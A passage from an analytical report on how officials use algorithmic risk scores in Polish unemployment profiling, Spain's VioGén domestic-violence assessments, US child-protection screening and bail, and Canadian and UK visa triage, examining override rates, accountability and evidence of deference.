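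Clerks refused fewer than 1% of the profiles, but there is good reason to doubt that this was because the profiles were usually right. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable, that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, and that the tool's basic variable was badly conceived. The designers had also adjusted the formula to fit their prior assumptions rather than the results of analysis. We can't tell from these faults how many people ended up in the wrong profile, or whether clerks working alone would have done better.

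### How Poland ended the scheme

An unemployed person who disagreed with her profile had no right of appeal. Poland's ombudsman, the Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2016), took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, partly for this reason. The ombudsman also objected that Article 34a(3c) of the employment act let the minister regulate profiling by order. The Polish constitution requires a statute before the state can oblige people to disclose personal information, and it limits what a minister may settle by regulation.

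On 6 June 2018, in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the Trybunał Konstytucyjny (Constitutional Tribunal) found Article 34a(3c) unconstitutional because rules about collecting and using personal data were in a regulation when they belonged in an act of parliament. In a separate, unanimous order, it told both houses of parliament and the minister to close legal gaps in the procedure for setting a profile.

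After five years, the government withdrew profiling rather than try to save it by writing the data rules into the statute and adding an appeal. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes this mainly to the Tribunal's judgment but also to the results of an evaluation in job centres. The case succeeded in holding those at the top to account, since an independent court examined what the minister had done and the government had to respond. It offered much less to someone who had spent two years in Profile III. The clerk was officially the decision-maker, but that person could not appeal to any body that would have made the clerk explain the profile.

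### How VioGén turns answers into protection

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to assess the risk that a man who has been violent towards his partner or former partner will attack her again. By January 2025 police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the ministry's current protocol (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). The caseload is still growing, with 106,972 active cases in October 2026, 54,968 of them involving women with children in their care (Europa Press, *Interior detecta en VioGén 106.972 casos activos*, 2026).

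When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a standard form about the attack, the man, the woman and any children. The version in use in 2022 had 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man had used a weapon or shown controlling behaviour. The officer is supposed to check the answers against several sources, such as witnesses and documents, and must finish an assessment before the woman leaves the station. The software combines the answers and assigns a risk level, which determines the measures police must take. The level also determines how often police repeat the assessment, using a second form. The table lists the main measures in the 2025 protocol. Each level generally includes the measures of the levels below it.

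| Risk level | Main measures for the woman | Main measures towards the man | Next routine assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency and 24-hour contact numbers, safety advice, contact in person or by phone | Police tell him to remain available and ask him to hand over any licensed weapons | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional random patrols near her home, work and children's schools; an escort to court or other appointments if there may be a risk | Regular checks that he is obeying court measures | Within 30 days |
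| High | If police have not found him, a discussion about moving her elsewhere | Frequent random surveillance; police ask prosecutors for a tracking device | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person; police watch her children's schools | Intensive monitoring of his movements | Within 72 hours |

The line between low and medium risk matters most, because regular protection begins at medium. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, cites data from November 2024 and puts about 85% of women in active cases at little risk of further harm. This is consistent with *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, in which Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reports that one in seven women who went to the police in 2021 received protection.

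### An override that only goes up

An officer may raise the level that the software assigns but may not lower it. This rule is easy to defend, because an officer who wrongly raises a level wastes police time on unneeded patrols, while one who wrongly lowers it may leave a woman to be killed. The restriction also passes the test for justified narrowing fairly well, since the ministry adopted it openly, wrote it down, could reverse it with a new instruction, and can explain it in a sentence.

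Officers have only limited permission to raise the level. Under the protocol, they should base an increase after the first assessment on signs of danger that the form's indicators do not reflect. This covers an officer who learns something the form has no box for, but not clearly one who has ticked every relevant box and thinks the software has given one of them too little weight. She would also find it difficult to argue about weights. AlgorithmWatch reports in *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* that it asked for the exact formula of the older version and did not get it.

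Raising a level also creates work, because the measures in the table are compulsory. If they exceed what the officer or her unit can provide, she must, under the protocol, notify whoever controls the staff and equipment and record the problem in VioGén. Accepting a "low" score avoids this work, which gives officers a practical reason not to raise it, even though the rule was meant to encourage caution. There is no direct evidence of how often this happens.

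Officers have more influence over the answers than over the result. They may redo the first form as many times as necessary within 72 hours to replace "don't know" answers with facts, and only the last version goes into the police file that the court receives. But an officer who thinks a level is too high could also change a doubtful "yes", much as a Polish clerk could choose a more useful answer, and the override statistics would not count it.

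### Where the 95% figure comes from

Officers leave about 95% of scores unchanged, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGen System*, which covers deaths up to 2021, and a 2024 New York Times investigation, which got the figure from Spanish officials. Neither source makes clear which years the percentage covers, and both describe the system before its latest revision, so the figure should not be taken as the rate for today's VioGén.

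Eticas concludes from the figure that the system, not the police, determines which protection each woman gets. That goes too far, because the officers may have looked carefully and agreed with the software. The Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), more cautiously describes the software as so much a part of police work that the human contribution is hard to separate from it.

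Its main case is that of Lobna Hemid, who reported her husband to the police in Madrid in 2022. An officer went through the 35 questions, VioGén returned "low risk", and the police accepted it. Her husband spent that night in custody and left the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. We can't tell from this case alone whether the officer deferred to the score against her own judgement, because she may also have thought the risk was low.

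### Who answered for a score that was too low

The ministry's 2025 protocol states that the officer adopts the final risk level, "in agreement or disagreement" with the software, using the available information and her own knowledge and experience. It adds that VioGén does not use machine learning and does not change its cut-off points as it runs. The protocol also states that the tool's accuracy depends closely on the quality of the data that police enter. An officer who accepts a score that proves too low could therefore be held accountable both for accepting it and for the data that produced it.

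In the best-known court case, the ministry was held responsible instead. In September 2016 a woman in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville, asked for protection from her husband. The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020) reports that she was denied it because he had no criminal record and officers had concluded that she was in little danger. The following month he stabbed her to death in the street in front of their two children. On 30 September 2020, Spain's National Court ordered the ministry to pay €180,000: €70,000 to each child and €20,000 to each of her parents. It found that the Guardia Civil, the police force that handled her complaint, had given her "inadequate" protection.

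Legal writers locate the mistake in different places. Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, treats the case as a failure by the people who should have checked the risk assessment. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, describes it as liability for a calculation error, which would place the mistake in the assessment itself. The family could be compensated without settling this question because the claim was against the state as a whole, which is Bovens's way round the problem of many hands. The case shows future officers that a low rating did not excuse the ministry.

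The case also shows a weakness in the judge's role as a check on the police. VioGén's score goes to the prosecutor and the judge as well as the police, and a judge can order protection whatever the police think. Here the judge refused a restraining order, citing the low score and the husband's clean record. The file would have shown the police and the judge in agreement, even though the judge had relied partly on the police assessment. Judges would check the police more effectively if they looked at the evidence before the score.

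### How well VioGén predicts, and what Spain has changed

Evidence on accuracy is limited. Inside Telecom's *The Algorithm Declared Her Safe, Then Her Husband Took Her Life*, a secondhand account of the Times investigation, puts the share of women who reported further harm at 8% of those rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk. If these figures are right, the software ranked the two groups correctly. But 14% is about one woman in seven, and some women who suffer further violence never report it. Repeat attacks among women at higher risk levels are harder to interpret because those women receive more protection. A low rate could mean that the software exaggerated the danger or that the police prevented further attacks.

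Eticas's audit found that VioGén undervalued psychological violence and newer forms of non-physical abuse. It also found that, among women whose partners killed them, those without children had systematically received lower scores than mothers. Eticas counts 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had made a report but had not received a risk level that brought police protection, though this total should be treated with caution because VioGén did not exist until 2007. Eticas also claims that the system gives out only as many "extreme" scores as the police can afford. The ministry says the cut-off points do not change while the system runs, but the designers could have taken budgets into account when they first set them.

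The old scale had a fifth level at the bottom, "unappreciated", which Eticas found in 45% of cases. Spain has since removed it because, according to the new protocol, some women rated at that level went on to suffer serious attacks. The Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025) dates the new platform, VioGén-2, to October 2024 and the protocol to 1 July 2025. Women who would have been rated "unappreciated" now rank as low risk, which is more accurate, but they still do not get the patrols that begin at medium risk. Two other changes may do more for accountability. The software now alerts judges to cases that could turn lethal and recommends further assessment. Police must also tell the woman her level and the main reasons for it, in a way that leaves a legal record, so she can point out a threat they overlooked.

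No evaluation of VioGén-2 appears to have been published yet. Sánchez (2026), in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*, reports that in November Spain's transparency council gave the interior ministry ten days to disclose the technical faults recorded in both versions, which is some of the information an evaluation would need. On 1 December the interior minister announced a new police assessment with indicators for digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad* (2026). These would address part of what Eticas criticised. The ministry prepared the new factors after studying dozens of murders and attempted murders, but Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, notes that the next government will have to introduce them.

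### What blind decisions would add

The override rates, 5% for Spanish police and less than 1% for Polish clerks, don't show that the police kept more independence. Such rates are ambiguous, as the three invented offices illustrated, and the Spanish rule makes these two even harder to compare. Under that rule, an officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it unchanged, so she appears in the statistics as accepting it.

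The published figure, 95% of scores left unchanged, does not show how often officers deferred to the software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officers assessed 1,000 women before seeing the software's scores. If they rated 50 women higher than the software did and 100 lower, and then raised all 50 scores, they would leave 95% unchanged without deferring in any case where the rules let them disagree. If they rated 200 women higher but raised only 50 of those scores, they would also leave 95% unchanged, but 150 women would receive less protection than the officers' first judgement would have given them.

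Spain could test how the score affects officers' decisions by asking them to record a risk level after the interview but before seeing the score. This would carry little risk, because officers would still set the final level under the existing rules. It would be harder to establish whether an officer's first judgement was better, because police protection changes what happens next. The test would also miss the effect of years of working with the same list of questions, because knowing what the form asks would already have influenced how the officer conducted the interview.

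In Poland, the same method would have needed an additional check, because a clerk could have written down "Profile II" and then adjusted an answer until the computer agreed. The clerk and the software would then appear to have agreed independently. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to interview some of the same people again and compare their answers with the file.

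## Child protection and bail in the United States: officials who kept their own judgement

American child-protection staff and judges have departed from risk scores much more often than the Polish clerks or Spanish police departed from theirs. Some child-protection offices ask staff to judge a case before they see its score, much like the blind decisions described above. Studies of these offices and courts are the best evidence that officials do not inevitably defer more and more to a tool.

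### How Allegheny County screens a call

When someone reports a concern about a child to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff decide whether the county will investigate the family ("screen in" the report) or not ("screen out"). They make more than 80 such decisions a day, according to Allegheny County (2024). Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses the county's records on a family to produce a score from 1 to 20.

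The first version, which staff used until late 2018, drew on demographic data and records of earlier child-protection cases, welfare benefits, criminal-justice involvement and mental-health or addiction treatment for everyone connected with the report. One model estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. A second estimated the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did. Each model scored every child, and the screen showed the highest score across all the children and both models. If a girl scored 4 on the first model and 15 on the second, and her brother scored 10 and 3, staff saw a 15.

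*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which a caseworker gathers information, assesses the danger to the child and recommends whether to investigate, and only then runs the scoring tool. A supervisor reads the report with the score and makes the final decision. For most scores the supervisor is free to decide either way. But if the foster-care model gives any child a score of 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory" investigation. The supervisor can still decide against investigating but has to document the reasons. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

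Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors still screened out 21% of the children in this "mandatory" group. An earlier study found that they screened out 34% of such reports. Neither figure is definitive, because the two studies selected cases differently and only the earlier one used the scores that staff had seen. Both are well above the Spanish 5%.

### When the tool showed wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, a fault in the tool's database queries turned some entries into zeros, so a family's history could drop out of the calculation. Most of the resulting scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. The fault gave researchers a rare chance to study the effect of false scores in real child-protection cases, since no ethics board would let them introduce such errors deliberately. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova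 (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with those shown on screen. Their data covered 11,802 reports that staff could choose whether to investigate, and left out allegations, such as sexual abuse, that the law requires them to investigate.

The staff did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score put them in the "mandatory" group, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

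Staff did not rely only on the displayed score. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Had they relied on the displayed score alone, the two shares would have been similar. The investigators' findings support these choices. They opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second.

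Families with a wrongly high score had less protection. Staff investigated 57% of the reports that the tool mistakenly labelled "mandatory", compared with 66% of all reports with that label. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for other reasons. But at lower scores too, De-Arteaga and colleagues found much less evidence that staff corrected overestimates than underestimates.

These results do not show that anyone noticed the errors. Staff could read the records the tool drew on, which were still correct. A caseworker who read the file carefully and gave the score little weight would have produced the same pattern without suspecting a fault. It is reassuring that officials can guard against a bad score without technical knowledge, but they have to keep reading the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to do so before the tool arrived,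 and ask whether later recruits would do as well.

### What staff did to the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report with a score of 15 or more. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 71% of reported Black children and 51% of reported white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

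The county then told the researchers that the data contained errors and sent a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, with the results below.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
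| The tool alone (imaginary policy) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding held after the correction, but a finding about accuracy did not. In the original analysis, the tool alone predicted later foster care and repeat reports better than the staff's decisions did (51.0% correct against 46.5%). In the corrected analysis, it did slightly worse (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The comparison is difficult in any case, because an investigation affects whether a child enters foster care.

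The table also supports a more modest claim than the one in the original title, that workers reduced disparities. Staff hardly changed the gap compared with their own decisions before the tool. They reduced it only relative to a policy of making the score binding, which the county never adopted. The figures show the risk of adopting that policy, but they can't show that the staff's decisions were fair because, as Cheng and colleagues accept, a real difference in children's needs could justify part of a gap.

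In 2021 the researchers also observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors. Nine thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public services and too low if they had little record. One caseworker wanted to screen out a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. Another recommended investigating a family with a score of 11 because of the combination of alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and untreated dental problems. Both caseworkers could have justified their decisions to a court or an auditor without mentioning the score, whereas an official who had only accepted the score could not.

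### What Douglas County's teams said about the score

People who explain their decisions in an interview may remember them as more reasoned than they were. In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers discuss each report and decide together whether to investigate, and researchers could study these discussions directly. The county's tool uses 460 pieces of information to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and again gives a score from 1 to 20. In a randomised trial, the county gave only some teams access to the score.

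The Douglas County trial can't establish whether the tool prevented injuries to children. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports a similar trial elsewhere in Colorado, explains that Douglas County drew lots by team and day to decide who saw the score. A family reported twice might therefore get a team with the score the first time and a team without it the second, which blurs any comparison of what later happened to the children. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. The trial did find slightly shorter discussions and some change in which families the county investigated.

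The county also filmed some of the meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. Teams with access to the risk scores were supposed to discuss each report and reach a first view before opening its score, so the transcripts often show what the team would have done without it.

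A high score changed the decision in only two reports. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about screening out an allegation of sexual abuse, and the team passed the report to colleagues who were already looking into the family. We can't treat this as a rate of 2 in 207, because only some of the teams could see a score. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but they could have missed a modest one in a sample this small.

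Teams treated a score that matched their own judgement as confirmation and mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. When a score differed from their judgement, they looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. Some of these reasons were good. For example, one team screened out a report despite a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the family's past problems. But some caseworkers doubted scores because they wrongly assumed that the tool counted parents' criminal records.

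Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that matched its own view. Similarly, officers in the Dutch police experiment trusted advice more when it matched their judgement. The Douglas County teams kept their independence, but the transcripts don't show whether their judgement was better than the score. Both times a team changed its decision, it chose to investigate. In the larger trial, teams that saw scores were also slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families, but no more likely to leave low-risk families alone. Officials may find it easier to defend an unnecessary visit than a missed case of abuse.

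### How a score can help people who do not follow it

The trial by Grimon and Mills, in another large Colorado county, suggests that a score need not be a waste of money even if it almost never changes a team's mind. They randomised households, so that teams could see a family's score either every time someone reported the family or never. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. When a score was available, teams looked at it in at least 73% of decisions.

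Children in the group without scores later averaged 0.166 hospital admissions for injury. The average was 0.034 (21%) lower in the group with scores. The p-value was 0.068, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. A wider index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not the method of combining them. The evidence is encouraging, though another trial could still overturn it.

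Teams with the score seem to have become better at choosing among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the high-scoring ones. The children they screened out went on to have fewer of these hospital visits than those screened out by teams without the score. When they sent an investigator, the investigator found an injury on about 11% of the children, compared with 6% for teams without the score.

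Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising a family's history in one number. Without it, a team has to piece that history together from old records while also considering the new allegation, which the tool does not take into account. With it, the team can concentrate on what has changed. The teams' notes fit this explanation. When the score was available, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

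Suppose one family scores 19 because of old reports, and a caller repeats a complaint the agency looked into last month. Another family scores 6, but the mother's new partner has just moved in and a teacher has noticed bruises. A team that followed the scores would visit the first family, where another visit would probably achieve little, while a team that used them as a summary of the past would visit the second. The example is invented, but 30% of the children with the highest score in the trial had been through an investigation in the previous year.

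A tool that works this way widens the considered layer of an official's decision space by helping her notice things she might have missed. An override rate would not show this, since a team that screened out a high-scoring family after a better discussion would look as if it had ignored the score. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that a simple reminder to think about family history would have worked as well as the score.

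Officials can also get good results by bringing their decisions closer to the score. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Such reports are a weaker measure than hospital records because they depend on someone noticing a child and making a report. Still, the result is a reason not to judge officials' work by their independence from a tool.

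### Kentucky's judges and one judge in Wisconsin

Kentucky's legislature wanted judges to follow risk scores more closely, and in 2011 it passed a law requiring them to consider a score when setting bail. Release without payment became the default for defendants with a low or moderate score, and a judge who decided otherwise had to give a reason. The law narrowed judges' choices openly, unlike the hidden narrowing in the old Dutch grants office.

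The economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). After the law took effect, judges set bail quite differently but released only a slightly larger share of defendants. Both changes faded over time as judges returned to their old habits. If the tool had steadily eroded their judgement, they would have relied on the score more each year. An agency that measured the tool's influence only in the first few months would have overestimated it.

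Whether officials' discretion makes decisions fairer seems to depend on who uses it and on what the tool recommends. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study by Alex Albright, who found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more, and together these patterns widened the racial gap. Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial gaps in detention after allowing for different trends between regions. In Allegheny County, however, staff kept the racial gap well below what the tool alone would have produced.

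A randomised study in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids the problem of regional trends. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) compared bail decisions in cases where the judge received a risk assessment with decisions in cases where the judge did not. Providing the assessment made little overall difference to the decisions. However, the study evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out. It is also unclear whether the judge disregarded the assessment or would usually have reached the same conclusion without it.

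### What let these officials keep their judgement

All of these officials had information that the score did not include. Allegheny staff could check the records, and the Colorado teams knew what the caller had alleged. Grimon and Mills report that the agency limited the tool to family history partly to remind staff that their own expertise still mattered. But extra information can't be enough by itself to keep officials using their own judgement. The Polish clerks met the unemployed person face to face, and many were critical of the profiling tool, yet they rejected fewer than 1% of its results.

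Time is a more likely part of the explanation. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and could talk it over with colleagues, while most Polish clerks had no time to consider a profile in detail. Allegheny caseworkers also consulted each other informally across their cubicles when they were unsure. Having to form a view before seeing the score probably helped too, since a team that has already reached a decision can compare it with the score.

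These officials could also depart from the score easily. A Douglas County team didn't need special permission, and a Kentucky judge had only to give a reason. Clerks in Poland, by contrast, feared trouble with their supervisors. One Douglas County team had a similar worry, that a supervisor might reverse its decision "because of the score". In Allegheny County, staff decisions moved sharply towards the tool for reports where departing from it needed a supervisor's approval. Those reports also had the highest scores, so we can't say how much of the change came from the approval rule.

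Professional standing seems to matter less than one might expect. It may help to explain why Kentucky's judges could return to their earlier practices, but American caseworkers also kept their own judgement, even though, as Eiermann and colleagues note, they tend to stay in the job only briefly and have a weak position in their organisations.

The comparison with Poland makes the time officials have and the difficulty of departing from the tool's advice the most plausible conditions, but the countries, jobs and tools also differ. None of these studies changed one condition while holding the others constant. A county could do so fairly easily, for example by requiring a supervisor's approval to depart from the advice in a random half of high-scoring reports, but it would have to decide whether it was willing to experiment with child safety.

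### New staff, extra work and the tool today

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior staff who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Senior staff were also far more likely to send an investigator, even when the score and other features of the case were the same. The less experienced workers may have been deferring to the tool, or they may have been using it sensibly while senior staff kept to old habits. In either case, as experienced staff leave, the office's decisions will probably follow the scores more closely, even if no individual becomes more deferential.

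Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found no significant change in how consistent call screeners were with each other, in accuracy or workload, after the county launched a shared risk score. Supporters often hope that such a score will at least make officials more consistent. The comparison covered only 11 screeners, all of whom had handled many reports both before and after the launch, so it left out anyone who had learned the job with the tool.

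Elsewhere, algorithms made decisions less consistent. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of observation at a child-welfare agency where caseworkers had to collect information about families and feed it to several algorithms. When the tools worked badly, staff did extra "repair work" to get cases moving again under the same deadlines, and their decisions became less reliable. One simple tool led to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly. The extra work may also weaken officials' independence by taking up time they need to question a result.

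Allegheny County still appears to use its tool; the county's undated *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as part of current practice. The tool has changed since researchers measured how staff responded to it. Allegheny County (2019) dates the second version to December 2018. According to Cheng and colleagues, that version stopped using welfare benefits to predict risk and introduced a label for low-risk reports. Reports with that label are screened out unless a supervisor overrides the default, so staff who want to investigate such a family now have to depart from the tool. In 2021 the researchers watched one caseworker prepare to do that for a girl whose mother was allegedly withholding her psychiatric medicine.

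## Visa and immigration triage in Canada and the United Kingdom

In visa work, software often sorts applications before an officer opens them, whereas the American caseworkers could read a family's records and weigh the new allegation alongside the score. The sorting can determine how long an application waits, who reads it and how closely. A visa triage system need not recommend anything, unlike the software that recommends whether US immigration officers should detain someone. An officer can decide every application herself and still treat two similar ones differently because the software sorted them differently.

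### How Canada sorts visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using software in 2018 to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. It added all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a briefing note for the minister.

The software first looks for routine applications. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of applications from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. The next step depends on two legal tests. An applicant is eligible if she meets the requirements for the visa, for instance by showing that she will leave when her stay ends. She is admissible if nothing else, such as a serious criminal record, bars her from the country.

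The software automatically approves eligibility for applications classed as routine, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. The software sorts the remaining applications by complexity and sends them to officers, who decide both eligibility and admissibility. Only an officer can refuse an application, according to a government answer published by openparliament.ca, and the system never recommends a refusal (IRCC, 2022).

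In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the department's published impact assessment of the system and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. The model is a decision tree, which sorts applications through a series of simple questions. The reviewers praised its transparency but suggested trying more complex models. IRCC kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. But according to the impact assessment, officers will not know the triage rules or receive any of the system's analysis, so that the software can't sway their judgement.

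Hiding the risk rating from the officer is a sensible precaution, since she can't defer to a rating she never sees. But she may still learn something from the state of the file. If eligibility has already been approved, she only has to check admissibility. She can reopen eligibility if she comes across information that affects it, but she has little reason to look for any. She has the same lawful options as before but will probably consider fewer of them, which in this case favours the applicant.

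The same precaution makes it harder to hold anyone to account for the sorting. An officer who refuses a visa can explain her decision but not why the application went into the slower pile, because her employer has chosen not to tell her.

### What applicants can find out

IRCC's impact assessment contains 65 questions about risk, only nine of which call for a longer written answer. It rates the system's overall impact as moderate, the second of four levels, and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Its stated reasons are that the software follows the law and only sorts applications and approves eligibility. The assessment also describes bias tests and audit trails, but many of the documents about them are not public. IRCC published the results on the Open Government Portal in January 2022, and the portal lists the record as last modified in January 2025.

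To compare this account with applicants' experience, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. They used software to group the posts by topic into 42 clusters. Three of these, with about 5% of the posts, were specifically about visitor visas, and the researchers read and coded them by hand.

In many of the posts, users tried to work out rules that nobody had explained. One user's friend had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal letter said his finances were insufficient. "Is this not enough?" the user asked. Others wondered whether a US visa or a particular nationality would speed things up. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused visas asked whether to try again before her baby was due in November.

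Das and colleagues describe three asymmetries. Officials can inspect the decision rules, while applicants have to guess at them. The assessment treats the system as uniform, but applicants believe their nationality affects how it handles them. The assessment also classes the effects as moderate and reversible, although a visa that arrives after a wedding or a birth may be useless.

These posts can't measure the effect of the triage. Applicants rarely mentioned algorithms, people with a quick approval have less reason to post, and any refusals came from officers. Rising demand could also explain the long waits. But the posts point to a weakness in the official argument that a system that can approve applications but not refuse them can do little harm. Automatic approvals shorten the wait for routine applicants. Everyone else benefits only if officers spend the time they save on the harder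 files, and Das and colleagues doubt that these applicants get much relief. IRCC replies that the software takes over clerical sorting and shortens processing times.

Canadian officers may also work from summaries produced by Chinook, an Excel-based tool that IRCC has used since 2018 to condense application files. Das and colleagues report immigration lawyers' complaints that officers sometimes relied on these summaries instead of reading the full application, and that refusals were generic and seemed unconnected to the evidence. IRCC maintains that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. That does not answer the lawyers' complaint, because a summary can omit a document that would have changed an officer's decision.

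The courts control this mainly by reviewing the reasons officers give. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that an administrative decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible in light of the facts and the law. A visa officer's reasons can be brief, but they have to deal with the important evidence. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant objected to the use of Chinook, and the Federal Court answered that a decision must be judged on its reasonableness, whether or not AI was used. This review gives officers an incentive to read the file properly before refusing, but it offers little protection against bad sorting, because the reasons for a refusal need not mention how the application was sorted.

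### How the UK rated applicants

British visa officers, by contrast, knew how the software had rated each applicant. In 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, began introducing a "streaming tool" that marked visa applications Green for low risk, Amber for medium risk or Red for high risk. The Home Office was then handling about 2.9 million applications a year.

David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined the tool twice. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes it as a series of yes-or-no questions that led to a colour. By 2018 it was an Access database that added up scores (Bolt, 2020, *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*). An applicant's score depended on nationality, on immigration abuses by similar groups of people over the past year, and on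 personal details such as occupation, age and travel history. None of this needed AI, and a minister later told parliament that the system had not used any (Malhotra, 2024, *Visas*).

The colour affected how much time an officer had to decide each application. The table shows how many visitor visas the Croydon office expected an officer to decide in a day and what happened to applications there in January and February 2017. The minutes per decision assume a seven-hour working day.

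| Rating | Expected decisions per day | Minutes per decision | Applications | Visas issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 6 | 13,560 | 96.4% |
| Amber | 35 | 12 | 3,662 | 81.1% |
| Red | 25 | 17 | 6,421 | 48.6% |

Officers sometimes had even less time. In Istanbul, a fourth category called "Super Green" had a benchmark of 100 decisions a day, but in November 2016 officers averaged 137 a day across all visitor visas, which left just over three minutes for each.

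Triage is meant to reduce the time spent on simple files, and Bolt called this sensible given the number of applications. But he warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", especially for Green applications. An officer with six minutes can confirm that nothing is obviously wrong, but is much less likely to find a detail that shows the software is wrong.

### How extra checks can make a rating look right

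Amber and Red applications went through further checks, which the Home Office called "enrichment". Officers might verify documents, telephone an applicant's employer or interview the applicant's UK sponsor. Croydon staff told inspectors that when someone temporarily deleted a single question from the tool, some applications that would normally have been Green became Amber. Officers then had to do the extra checks, even though the applicants were no riskier than before.

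Bolt was also concerned that confirmation bias would lead officers to look for evidence that fitted the colour and give too little weight to evidence that didn't. But even an unbiased officer will find more problems where she looks harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office receives 1,000 Green and 1,000 Red applications, and that 100 in each group contain a false document. Officers find 20 of these in their quick checks of Green files and 80 in their longer checks of Red files, so the office refuses 2% of Green applicants and 8% of Red ones. In the office's records, Red applicants then appear four times as likely to submit a false document, although the true rate is the same in both groups.

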